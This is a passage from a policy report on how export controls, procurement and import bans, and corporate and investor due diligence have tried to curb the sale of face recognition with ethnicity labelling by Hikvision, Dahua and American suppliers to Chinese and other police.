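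If the buyer were a city police bureau in China, the 2024 proposal would add a licence requirement for every part on the Commerce Control List, whatever the reason for its listing. Ordinary cameras might still be exported without a licence if they were not on the list. If the buyer were the police in Cambodia, the licence requirement would depend on the date. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS removed Cambodia from Group D:5 in February 2026 to match a change in the American arms embargo list. The removal was unrelated to how Cambodian police use cameras.

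### What licence figures can show

Licence statistics show very little about how strictly face recognition exports are controlled, because most sales don't need a licence and so count as neither approvals nor refusals. Neither list has an entry for face recognition, so figures sorted by list entry can't separate it from other products.

The groups that wrote to BIS in 2024 also complained that the agency's most recent country reports covered 2022, left out some countries and often grouped products into broad series. Customs data don't help, because face recognition has no clear code and would probably fall under "other" in a category such as recording media. The groups asked for more detailed, anonymised figures, some of them published every six months. Even if BIS agreed, the figures would be useful only once it had added face recognition to the control list.

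### Agreements between governments

When only one country controls an export, buyers mostly turn to suppliers elsewhere, so governments try to coordinate. The main forum for dual-use items is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has about 40 member states, including the United States, Russia and most EU members, but not China. Members agree on common control lists by consensus, and each enforces them under its own law.

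Scandals can prompt governments to control surveillance exports. According to the Council of the European Union, the Libyan government's use of interception tools led to controls on such equipment in 2012. No comparable scandal has led to controls on facial recognition. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its proposed control-list entries for the technology "unilateral", meaning they didn't come from a multilateral agreement.

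The United States can be slow to control a surveillance product even when its partners agree on it. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned worldwide controls on certain telecommunications surveillance systems, to match rules its partners had already adopted, and hoped to issue them that July. A year later, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed the rule among long-term actions, meaning BIS did not expect to act on it for at least 12 months.

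The other agreement, which grew out of the 2021 Summit for Democracy, is a code of conduct that the United States launched in 2023 with about two dozen states. According to the same Morrison Foerster article on JD Supra, the states made a political commitment to use export controls against the spread of goods, software and technology that enable serious human rights abuses. The code is voluntary, and each government decides which products it covers. The 2024 proposal could have shown the other states what such a control on facial recognition might look like, but it has disappeared from the agenda, so they have no US rule to copy.

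### When the seller is Chinese

None of these rules normally applies to the most common case, in which a Chinese firm sells its own system to a third country. The EU regulation controls exports from EU territory, so it does not cover a camera shipped from Hangzhou to Kathmandu.

American export rules can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If a Chinese integrator buys controlled American software and resells it to Nepal, the resale may also need a licence. If BIS had adopted the 2024 proposal, American face recognition software inside a Chinese system could also have counted towards the 25% threshold for controlled American content. But Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime write their own software, so the proposal would have done little to restrict their exports.

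China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the government require licences for dual-use items. The criteria include national security and interests, international obligations, the end user and the end use, but not human rights. "National interests" is broad enough that Beijing could probably use it to stop a sale of ethnicity recognition software, but it has no obvious reason to do so, since Chinese police have included the function in their own tenders.

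China has also made it riskier for companies to comply with foreign rules inside the country. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes blocking rules that let the Chinese government order companies not to comply with certain foreign measures, and supply chain rules that let it investigate and retaliate against companies involved in such measures. Foreign companies that gather information on their supply chains to comply with export controls may attract scrutiny. For example, an American or European supplier may get into trouble with the Chinese authorities for asking a Chinese distributor which police force will get its chips, even though its own government expects it to ask.

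## Bans on buying and importing the equipment

A government that can't control Chinese exports can still decide what its own agencies buy and what companies may sell in its market. Several governments have restricted Chinese camera makers this way. The United States has gone furthest, in four steps.

| Measure | What it bars | What stays legal | Installed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, in force August 2019 | Purchases by federal agencies | Purchases by private buyers | May stay, unless a contract, grant or other rule requires removal |
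| FCC rule, November 2022 | Approval of new models | Sale of models approved earlier | May stay |
| FCC ban, June 2026 | Import and marketing of older models; for Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, only for police, government and other listed uses | Sale of those three firms' older models to homes and ordinary shops | May stay, but replacements get no exemption |
| FCC component rule, October 2026 | Approval of new devices that contain listed firms' electronics | Devices with an earlier approval or a pending application | May stay |

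### How the American rules work

Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, one of the yearly laws that set US military policy, names five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The list doesn't match the evidence on ethnicity labelling. It omits Uniview, Megvii and SenseTime, which all have a documented link to such labelling, but includes Hytera, which mainly makes radios.

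The purchasing ban alone doesn't require owners to remove cameras they have already installed. Coram, a video security vendor, says owners have to remove them when a federal contract or grant, a state purchasing law, an insurer or a company policy requires it. In late 2019, more than 2,700 cameras from barred companies were still running at US military installations and other sites, according to Biometric Update's *Thousands of cameras from banned companies operating in U.S. facilities*. The security firm that detected them couldn't see every government network, so the real number was probably higher.

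The other three measures come from the FCC, which can restrict cameras because electronic devices that emit radio energy generally need its authorisation before sale. In November 2022 it stopped authorising new equipment on its Covered List. The list covers all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but covers such equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera only when it is used for public safety, government facilities, surveillance of critical infrastructure, or other national security purposes.

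This limit has made no practical difference for new models. Each of the three firms must submit a plan for keeping its products away from the listed uses before the FCC will authorise any new models. By June 2026 the FCC had approved no plans, because a federal appeals court had thrown out its definition of "critical infrastructure" in 2024. The definition covered everything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy, including food and agriculture, and the court found it implausible that all of this was critical. While the FCC worked on a new definition, Hikvision couldn't get new cameras approved for any use, including in a private garage.

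Older models stayed on sale, although the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that they were often "functionally identical" to the newer ones it had barred. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) therefore banned their import and marketing. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, this ban applies only to the listed uses. It reached more models than the 2022 rule, and news reports described it as an expansion, but a shopkeeper could still lawfully buy an old Hikvision camera even though no new model could be approved.

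Hytera asked the FCC to exempt spare parts and replacements. The FCC refused, saying an exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban. A police department can therefore keep its Hikvision cameras until they fail, but no dealer may sell it another one. The FCC also suspended the ban for critical infrastructure until it had a new definition of the term. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (July 2026) provided a definition that keeps the 16 sectors but counts only systems vital to the country.

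The same July order created the component rule, which took effect on 13 October. The FCC now refuses another company's device that contains a listed firm's "logic-bearing" hardware if it would have refused the device had the listed firm made all of it. "Logic-bearing" hardware covers digital parts with timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026). In practice, this includes nearly every chip. The FCC gave screws and nails as examples of exempt parts.

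The FCC issued its first two refusals on 22 October, for a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Smalley reported that both contained a chip from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, which advertises built-in face-detection algorithms. The FCC refused the dashboard camera because it would refuse one made by Huawei.

The component rule doesn't cover software, though the FCC has proposed to add it. This is a large gap in controlling ethnic profiling, because an unlisted company could put a listed firm's face analysis program on a camera with American chips, and the rule wouldn't stop the sale.

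### Hikvision stops supplying cameras

On 2 December 2026, the trade magazine Security Today reported that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying video surveillance cameras to the US market. The magazine wrote that the company was "not necessarily leaving" the American security market.

If the withdrawal covers only cameras, Hikvision's door-control products could stay on sale. Its American range has included a face recognition terminal and several door stations, according to the FCC's *Notice of Violation* (2026). The Hikvision equipment at the Yanqi school in Xinjiang, one of the best-documented cases, also consisted of face recognition terminals.

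Hikvision could still lawfully sell older cameras for private use, so no single rule forced it out. But it had no way to replace those models as they aged. The July order also requires a listed firm to get full certification for any change to an existing product. Hikvision sued in December 2025 to challenge the FCC's power to limit earlier approvals. In June it told the South China Morning Post that the ban on older models was "a politically motivated move that lacks statutory authority" (Deng 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*). The judges didn't seem persuaded by Hikvision's appeal at a hearing in October 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

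Hikvision's American sales had been falling for years. In October 2019, two months after the federal purchasing ban took effect, senior vice president Huang Fanghong said on an earnings call that the US business was shrinking, TechCentral reported. The market research firm ABI Research described the 2019 and 2022 bans as a significant blow to Hikvision's and Dahua's market share. The loss is hard to measure because Hikvision publishes its overseas revenue as a single total.

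Some American businesses still depended on Hikvision nearly seven years after Section 889 took effect. When the FCC asked for comments on the June 2026 ban, one dealer reported $500,000 of Hikvision stock and another $200,000. A third, with $28,000 of stock, said that Hikvision accounted for all of its annual revenue. ABI Research therefore goes too far in writing that the 2022 rule effectively stopped the two firms' sales into the United States.

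### Canada, Britain, Australia and India

Canada ordered Hikvision's local company to close instead of restricting its products one by one. Industry Minister Mélanie Joly issued the order in June 2025 after a security review under the Investment Canada Act, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Canada bans Chinese surveillance firm Hikvision over national security concerns*. Government bodies may no longer buy or use Hikvision products, as SecurityWeek's *Canada Gives Hikvision the Boot on National Security Grounds* reported, and the government began checking its properties for cameras already installed. The order didn't require private owners to remove theirs.

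The American rules are nearly the opposite of Canada's. Hikvision's US subsidiary may stay in business, but the FCC restricts what it sells. A Canadian shop could in principle still buy a Hikvision camera from an independent importer, but it would have no local Hikvision subsidiary to provide sales and support.

Britain and Australia have mostly restricted the equipment in their own government buildings. The British health department stopped buying Hikvision cameras in April 2022. That November the government told all departments to stop installing such equipment at sensitive sites. In Australia, an audit by the opposition senator James Paterson found at least 913 Hikvision and Dahua devices on government premises, and the Department of Defence announced in February 2023 that it would remove those in its buildings. A 2021 scan found about 7,000 times as many Hikvision and Dahua camera networks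 outside China.

India's navy had a stricter policy on cameras already installed than any of these governments. In September 2021 it reportedly told its units to stop buying from Hikvision and to replace and destroy the Hikvision cameras they had.

For the wider market, India chose certification. Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected cameras have had to submit hardware, software and source code for security testing before they can sell new models in India. The requirement applies to manufacturers of every nationality, so a Chinese firm could in principle pass. It is also the only one of these measures that requires officials to look inside the product. An examiner who read source code like Dahua's would see an option for Uyghur faces. But examiners are testing for security weaknesses, so they would have no reason to fail a camera over an ethnicity field.

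There are few figures on how any of these measures affected imports. Customs codes classify goods by type, not brand, so a fall in camera imports from China could mean fewer cameras from Hikvision, from its unlisted rivals, or from both.

### Relabelled cameras and wrong labels

Other companies sell Hikvision equipment under their own brands, as they do with Dahua's. IPVM's *Hikvision Overview* calls Hikvision "sometimes a hidden provider", and IPVM keeps a directory of the relabelled products.

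The FCC made clear in 2022 that a product covered by American restrictions remains covered whatever name is on it, but finding out who made it is difficult. A company applying for authorisation has to certify that its equipment isn't covered and state whether the company is on the Covered List. An unlisted seller of relabelled Dahua cameras can truthfully say it isn't on the list, so the FCC depends on it to be honest about the cameras. In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on requiring a signed list of every company that produced the device.

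The component rule helps because relabelling a camera doesn't change its chips. An inspector who finds a HiSilicon chip in a relabelled camera can now have the product refused without proving who assembled it. The rule closes only part of the loophole for rebranded products, though Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* describes it as closing the loophole. If the chips come from an unlisted firm, the inspector still has to trace the manufacturer. The rule also doesn't apply to relabelled cameras that the FCC approved earlier.

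Sellers sometimes market banned equipment as compliant without hiding the brand. In November 2023 IPVM confirmed that the distributor ADI had listed products under the Dahua and Hikvision names as compliant with the federal purchasing ban. An official who relied on that listing could have broken the law. In an August 2026 settlement that covers only Nebraska, ADI and another company, Resideo, agreed to stop selling both brands there. In *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* (2026), the Nebraska Attorney General accused them of marketing home cameras as safe with "misleading labeling".

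Manufacturers' own paperwork is not a dependable check either. For some equipment, the FCC lets the supplier test a product and declare that it complies. It took an investigation by FCC engineers to show that ten of Hikvision's test reports didn't support its declarations, mostly because the devices gave off more radio interference than the rules allow. Three of the ten models, including a colour camera in June 2023, went on the American market after the FCC adopted its ban on new models. Hikvision may have completed the paperwork for them before the ban, and the FCC's notice doesn't accuse it of breaking the Covered List rules.

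The July order also requires online shops to show the FCC's identification number beside each certified device, so that buyers and officials can look it up. Large platforms had already removed more than four million unauthorised devices in a joint effort with the FCC, but that figure covers all kinds of electronics and doesn't show how many were Chinese cameras.

### Lost sales were mostly in the wrong places

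The bans probably reduced Hikvision's and Dahua's sales in the United States. That would reduce ethnic profiling only if the lost customers included police who were profiling a minority, or if the losses changed what the firms sell to such police.

The first condition is mostly not met. The best-documented cases of surveillance against ethnic groups are in Xinjiang and elsewhere in China, and in Kathmandu, Hebron, East Jerusalem and St Petersburg. None of these places is in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia or India.

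New York's police have reportedly sought technology to filter faces by race or ethnicity. The American bans wouldn't prevent such filtering, because they depend on who made the equipment. A police department that replaces a Hikvision camera with one from an unlisted company can still use such software on the new camera, unless another law forbids it.

Hikvision's overseas revenue kept growing while its American business shrank, but this doesn't show that the American bans shifted sales to other countries. The bans would lead police in Nepal, for example, to buy more Hikvision cameras only if the company responded by cutting its prices there, sending more salespeople or offering stock that it could no longer sell in America. Much of the growth might have happened anyway.

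A researcher could test this by comparing Hikvision's prices and shipments in countries without bans with those of a camera maker that had never sold much in the United States. If Hikvision's prices fell further or its sales rose faster than the other company's after each American measure, that would be good evidence of diversion. No such comparison seems to exist. The existing evidence can't show that the bans pushed cameras towards abusive police, and the accounts give no sign that those police found cameras harder to buy.

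The bans could still put pressure on the firm. A company that does a lot of business in a rich country has a reason to drop a function if doing so would save that business. Whether the bans create such a reason depends on the grounds for them.

### What would lift a ban

Governments justify nearly all of these measures on national security grounds. Hikvision's *Update on Recent U.S. Legislative Amendment* noted in 2018 that the amendment behind Section 889 cited "alleged security threats". The FCC relies on Congress's finding that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. IPVM reported that an official in Britain called Hikvision "state-backed" and argued that hostile countries meant to use it to "exploit" the UK. Joly found that Hikvision Canada's operations would be "injurious to Canada's national security" but didn't say how, according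 to TRT World.

The Entity List differs from these bans because BIS put Hikvision on it over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The two kinds of measure also require different things of the company, though it's easy to read them as one campaign. SecurityInfoWatch's *Canada Orders Hikvision to Cease Operations, Cites National Security Concerns* mentions both in its account of the Canadian order.

If Hikvision deleted every ethnicity function, gave up its contracts in Xinjiang and let independent auditors confirm this, it would have a real case for removal from the Entity List. Its position under Section 889 wouldn't change, because Congress named the company and set no human rights condition that it could meet. The FCC could approve a plan that kept Hikvision's new cameras away from police and government buyers in the United States, but the plan wouldn't cover police in China. Canada hasn't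 said which harm Hikvision would need to fix.

If Hikvision persuaded Congress that its cameras were secure, perhaps after a change of ownership, it could return to the American market even if it still sold Uyghur detection in China.

Security may well be a good enough reason for these bans. A government doesn't need a human rights case to keep a foreign state's cameras out of its defence ministry. But to use its purchasing power against ethnic profiling, it would need a different rule, for example that its agencies won't buy from any company that offers an ethnicity classifier anywhere in the world. Such a rule would also apply to Uniview, and to any American or European developer that offers one. It would give each company something specific to change, if somebody could check the software it sells in other countries.

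The United States would now find it harder to use such a rule on Hikvision. It can't threaten to take away camera sales that the company has already given up, so it would have to offer to let Hikvision back into the US market.

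## Checks by companies and investors before a sale

Export rules allow most sales of face recognition to foreign police, so the seller's own decision is often the last check before delivery. Most standards for making that decision are voluntary.

### What the standards ask of a seller

The most widely used standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and "should address adverse human rights impacts with which they are involved". The U.S. Department of State's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019) quotes this passage at the top.

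How much a company has to do depends on how it is involved in the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help remedy it. If its product is linked to the harm only through a customer's conduct, it should use whatever influence it has over that customer to prevent or reduce the harm. The maker of an ordinary camera that police later move outside a mosque is probably only linked to the profiling, while a developer that follows a police specification to write software that alerts them when it detects a Uyghur face contributes to it.

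The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, turned these principles into six steps: adopt a policy, look for harm, stop or reduce it, check whether that worked, report publicly, and help remedy any harm done. *Downstream due diligence in the CSDDD* (2023), a brief by campaign groups, applies the six steps to customers as well as suppliers. In its mining example, a company that buys metal from a working mine is too late to help the people displaced when the mine opened, but the firm that sold the digging machines could have done something. Like the machine seller, a camera seller has most of its influence before delivery.

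The State Department published more specific guidance for surveillance products on 30 September 2020. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department issues human rights compliance guidance for exporters of surveillance* (2020) describes it as particularly helpful for exports that don't need a licence, which is usually the case for face recognition. The guidance is voluntary, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020) notes.

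Industry's main objection was practical. ITIF (2019), a Washington technology policy think tank, told the department that many companies have no way to judge whether a foreign agency is likely to misuse a product, and asked the department to give them more help.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose an American developer gets an order for watchlist software to run on 2,000 police cameras in a foreign city. A minority makes up a tenth of the city's population, the order comes through a local integrator, and no licence is needed. The State Department's draft due diligence steps cover the product, the buyer, local law and the intermediaries, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US State Department Seeks Feedback on Amorphous Human Rights Due Diligence*. The developer then has to settle the contract and decide whether to sell.

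A check before a sale starts with what the product can do, including functions the customer didn't order. The warning sign is an ethnicity field in the software kit or a request for one in the tender. The draft suggests tailoring the product to reduce misuse, so the developer could delete the field and limit the size of the watchlist. The police could still fill a short watchlist with members of an ethnic minority.

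Next, the developer can look up the buyer's record in UN reports, court cases and the local press. It is a bad sign if the police have a history of detaining members of the minority before religious festivals, or if the plan puts 300 of the 2,000 cameras outside the minority's places of worship.

Under the draft, the developer should also check whether local surveillance law is consistent with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects privacy and forbids discrimination. It is a warning sign if police can put anyone on a watchlist without review by a court or other independent body, or if the law defines "extremism" so loosely that ordinary worship could count.

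The integrator also needs checking, because it may be hiding the real user if it won't name the police unit or wants a general licence it can reuse for other customers. The Russian developer Tevian, for example, didn't know which of its partners used its ethnicity labels.

The contract can forbid watchlists based on ethnicity and give the developer the right to inspect the buyer's watchlists and suspend updates. If a buyer accepts the ban but strikes out the inspections, the developer has reason to doubt that the buyer will comply.

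If the buyer rejects every safeguard that would matter, the developer should refuse to sell. Under the UN principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Wrongful detention is grave, can affect many people and is hard to undo, so even a moderate risk of it should stop the sale. The developer would lose the order, perhaps to a less scrupulous competitor, and nobody would penalise it for selling.

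### What EU law will require from 2029

The EU is making due diligence compulsory for very large companies, though it has mostly left out what their customers do. It adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026. The directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026), the thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover inside it exceeds €1.5 billion, whatever their headcount.

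Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Companies' duties begin on 26 July 2029 and reporting begins on 1 January 2030, according to HSF Kramer's *CSRD and CSDDD Amendment Directive published in the Official Journal*.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) limits checks on customers by how it defines a company's "chain of activities". The chain includes design, manufacture and parts on the supply side, but only distribution, transport and storage that business partners carry out for the company on the customer side. A European camera maker will have to check how its distributor treats warehouse staff, but not whether the police who buy the cameras use them to watch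 a minority. It won't have to check the distributor either if the product is subject to EU dual-use controls and the authorities have approved the export.

This omission wasn't an oversight, since the human rights federation FIDH had pointed out during the EU negotiations that the drafts didn't mention product use. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argued in its *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* that many of the technology sector's most severe risks lie with customers, and that companies had too little incentive to follow the voluntary standards they had signed up to.

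The directive covers a company's own operations, so a lawyer might argue that writing an ethnicity classifier is itself an operation that harms people. No court can rule on that argument before 2029. The revision also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so anyone seeking compensation would have to rely on a member state's national law.

The new threshold probably excludes Hikvision. The company earned RMB 27.22 billion overseas in 2025, or about €3.4 billion at 8 yuan to the euro. It would need to earn about 44% of that in the EU to be covered, compared with 13% under the old threshold. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon are well above the new threshold, but their duties won't extend to what police do with their products.

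The rules that bind sellers today are mainly export laws, including the EU requirement that an exporter notify its government if it knows of a planned abuse. The UN and OECD standards carry no fines.

### Hikvision's assurances and the Hainan contract

Hikvision has said more than once that it gave up minority recognition. IPVM obtained a statement in which the company told the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and was "no longer available in current products".

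The statement did not make clear whether Hikvision had removed both functions that IPVM had found. One, from May 2018, only sorted people into minority and non-minority. The other, in the camera listing that IPVM found in 2019, named Uyghurs. The statement fits the first much better, so it could be true even if Hikvision had removed only that one. Hikvision's public relations director declined to clarify.

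Hikvision renewed its assurance in July 2022. That December, a $6 million contract from the government of Chengmai County, in the southern island province of Hainan, cast doubt on it. The China Project, citing a copy that IPVM had obtained, reported that the contract specified a range of Hikvision equipment, including a product with Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration". Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns on religious freedom, quotes the field as "Whether ethnic minority: unknown, non-minority, Uyghur", which means Uyghur was the only minority the software could report.

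The equipment ran on Nvidia hardware more than three years after the US government restricted sales to Hikvision. Nvidia told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products", and Hikvision didn't reply.

The China Project later corrected its article to clarify that the county hadn't awarded the contract directly to Hikvision. Another firm was to supply the equipment, and it might have copied an old specification into the paperwork. The phrase "standard configuration" makes that less likely, because it describes a product as it normally ships, not something the buyer added. Nobody can be sure without inspecting the installed software, but the contract is the best available evidence of whether Hikvision kept its promise, and it suggests that Hikvision did not.

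A second case followed within a year. IPVM's *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities* (2023) describes a "smart campus" project at a Chinese state university that required alerts when students fasted. Hikvision's British and Irish office claimed that the company hadn't delivered that feature. Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project asked why the company would do business with such a customer, a question that due diligence is supposed to answer before a company bids.

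### The review that Hikvision commissioned

In January 2019 Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its five big police projects in Xinjiang. Hikvision has published one sentence of the result, in which Prosper's team said it did not find that the company had entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", had committed abuses knowingly or intentionally, or had "acted in willful disregard".

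Prosper was less reassuring at a company event near Sydney in March 2023, according to a recording that IPVM shared with Axios (*Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs*, 2023). Hikvision had bid on about 15 projects in Xinjiang and won five. The review team received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 line by line. It was most concerned by the Moyu contract, which singled out Uyghurs and required the monitoring of places of worship. Prosper recalled telling Hikvision, "We're not going to absolve the company", and that there were "some flags you should have looked at".

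Prosper attributed the lapse to a "cultural divide" between Western concern for individual rights and Chinese concern for collective ones. That excuse is hard to accept, because reading a contract is enough to see that it singles out an ethnic group.

The published sentence is also narrower in scope than the UN principles. Prosper's team looked for intent and knowledge. Under the principles, a company can contribute to harm without intending it, and should have looked for the risk beforehand. Hikvision could therefore have lacked intent and knowledge and still have fallen short of the principles, which is roughly what Prosper told its partners in private.

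Hikvision has still used the sentence widely. When Fraser Sampson, then Britain's surveillance camera commissioner, questioned Hikvision in 2021, the company cited the review and said operational matters were "not within our remit". Sampson replied that the Xinjiang contracts were "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement" and were meant to last two decades. Hikvision offered a private meeting but called the details "commercially confidential", according to Healy. Public reporting is one of the OECD's six steps, and one sentence from a review does little to meet it.

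### Who ended which contracts in Xinjiang

Hikvision and Dahua each announced in December 2024 that they had ended five contracts in Xinjiang. The two announcements are easy to confuse.

Hikvision's five contracts were for the projects that Prosper had reviewed, in a district of the regional capital, Urumqi, and in Moyu, Pishan, Yutian and Lop counties. The company won them in 2017, and Healy puts their combined value at about $275 million. Hikvision's *关于终止五个 PPP 项目合同的公告* (2024), a stock exchange filing, states that the systems were complete by 2018 and had entered a maintenance period of 10 to 20 years. The company and the local authorities agreed to end the contracts, and Hikvision's local project companies will now only settle their remaining debts.

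Dahua announced its exit from projects in Xinjiang later that month but gave no reason. The projects dated from 2016 and 2017, and some had already ended by the time it told investors, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*.

Hikvision's filing doesn't mention human rights. The US had blacklisted its five project companies 21 months earlier, and Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* presumed that Hikvision wanted to head off further sanctions from the incoming Trump administration. The article also says many Chinese local governments were short of money, which is another good reason to end a maintenance contract early.

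Ending the contracts is a real change because Hikvision had agreed to operate these systems itself. But the filing contains nothing about removing cameras or switching off software, and the local authorities presumably still have both. The filing also doesn't rule out ordinary equipment sales in the region, such as the Hikvision face terminals that the Yanqi school had ordered only two months before.

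Both firms gained little visible benefit from their exits. Within weeks they were on the Pentagon's updated list of Chinese military companies, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DOD's list of Chinese military*. Six months later, Canada ordered Hikvision's local company to close. Hikvision told Reuters that Canada's decision seemed to be "driven by the parent company's country of origin", according to GDN Online. Hikvision has an interest in saying this, but a company that believes it is being penalized for its country of origin has little reason to give up a second set of contracts.

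### American suppliers to Chinese police

American companies aren't controlled by the Chinese state, so their record is a better test of voluntary checks, and that record isn't good. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, Kang (2025) found that American firms had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press. The investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked and public documents and more than 100 interviews.

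| Company | What the investigation found | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the national police system from 2009; Chinese agents sold its i2 police analysis software, including in Xinjiang | Has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015; suspended business with Huadi in 2019; has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police |
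| Dell and VMware | Sold cloud software and storage to police, or to bodies that gave police data, in Xinjiang and Tibet as late as 2022 | Dell follows export controls; VMware's current owner, Broadcom, didn't comment on the record |
| Seagate | Advertised hard drives in 2022 as helping police "control key persons" | Follows the laws of the places where it operates |
| Microsoft | Its software ran in Xinjiang's policing and data systems | Found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" in updates to the national police system |
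| Esri | Sold mapping software that lets police detect when blacklisted Uyghurs or Tibetans leave an area | Denied involvement |

Several of these replies are about obeying the law, and the companies may well have done so. Four practising lawyers told the agency that such sales could go against at least the spirit of American export law at the time, though the companies denied this. But under the UN principles, companies should do more than comply with the law, and the replies are weak by that standard.

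The findings also weaken ITIF's objection that companies can't tell how a foreign agency will behave. IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate used the Chinese authorities' terms, including "stability maintenance" and "abnormal gatherings", in their marketing, so someone in each company knew what the customer wanted.

ITIF's point is stronger for a chip maker several sales away from the police. At least eight Chinese police projects required Intel and Nvidia chips for Uyghur detection, according to IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*. Intel condemned the use and said it hadn't known about it. Intel could have searched the tenders, as IPVM did, but it couldn't easily have stopped a distributor from filling the orders.

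A company can also end a relationship too late. Landasoft, a Shanghai firm, spent years selling IBM's i2 software to Chinese police. IBM says it cut ties in 2014, but by 2015 Landasoft was promoting its own version, which leaked emails show it had copied from i2. That version later powered Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

### Thermo Fisher's regional halts

Thermo Fisher, an American biotechnology company, makes kits that police use to identify people by their DNA. In 2019 it said it would stop selling its identification equipment in Xinjiang, but The New York Times later found that police there were still getting the company's equipment through Chinese resellers. Around the end of 2023, Thermo Fisher also stopped selling DNA kits in Tibet.

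Kang found that until August 2025, when the Associated Press asked about it, Thermo Fisher advertised its kits to Chinese police on its website as made for the country's people, including minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans. The company also promoted its products to Chinese police at conferences or trade shows that year. It told the Associated Press that it follows export controls.

Halting sales in only two regions leaves police in the rest of China as customers, and Uyghurs and Tibetans live there too. IBM's ban on sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet has the same weakness. A company worried about ethnic profiling would do better to stop selling the profiling function everywhere, or stop selling to all of China's police, which would cost far more.

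### Investors and courts

Investors can do their own due diligence and sell their shares. The Council on Ethics for Norway's sovereign wealth fund, then worth $1.35 trillion, recommended divesting from Hikvision because it had committed to operating the Xinjiang projects for 11 to 21 years. Healy quotes the council's finding of "an unacceptable risk" of further contributions to abuse. Hikvision didn't answer the council's specific questions and pointed to Prosper's investigation instead.

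There seems to be no published estimate of how such exclusions affected a surveillance firm's sales or its ethnicity functions. The effect is probably small, because when a fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses money only if it later has to issue new shares at a lower price. Hikvision is profitable and has received about $6 billion in Chinese government loans. SenseTime did need new money in 2021, but it completed its share sale without American investors.

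The EU directive won't add much pressure on funds. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the preamble to the 2024 text excludes the customer side of a regulated financial firm's business, although the articles don't repeat this exclusion.

Lawsuits could in theory cost a supplier more than an exclusion, but they can take so long to reach trial that they are unlikely to influence a sales team much. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the American network equipment maker Cisco over its work on China's national police system. Kang reviewed a 2008 Cisco presentation that advertised its products as able to identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. In September 2025, 17 years after the presentation, Cisco was asking the US Supreme Court to throw out the ruling that had let the case proceed. Cisco disputes the allegations and has warned that they could "open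 the floodgates" to suits over legal exports of standard products.

### When the buyer is the seller's own government

Sceptics argue that voluntary checks can't work when the seller's own government is the customer, and Hikvision's record mostly supports this view. Healy found that the company had co-written at least three police standards that include fields for ethnicity. The Chinese state also controls Hikvision, so a manager who refused a police order on human rights grounds would be refusing the company's owner.

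In the best-documented cases, companies' own checks missed a problem or let it through before a journalist or researcher found it. Defenders of these checks can point to suppliers that have more business to lose in other markets. AxxonSoft removed its ethnicity function after IPVM found it, and Nvidia says it has ended its relationships with two Chinese surveillance firms. American sales to China's surveillance industry also slowed from 2019, though sanctions were partly responsible.

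Hikvision also cares about foreign markets, where it earns 29% of its revenue. In 2024 it joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge that includes human rights, according to Hikvision (2025). Foreign pressure led it to delete web pages, hire Prosper and perhaps leave five contracts. By its own account, losing those contracts had no material effect on its results. There is no good evidence that the pressure changed what it sells to Chinese police.

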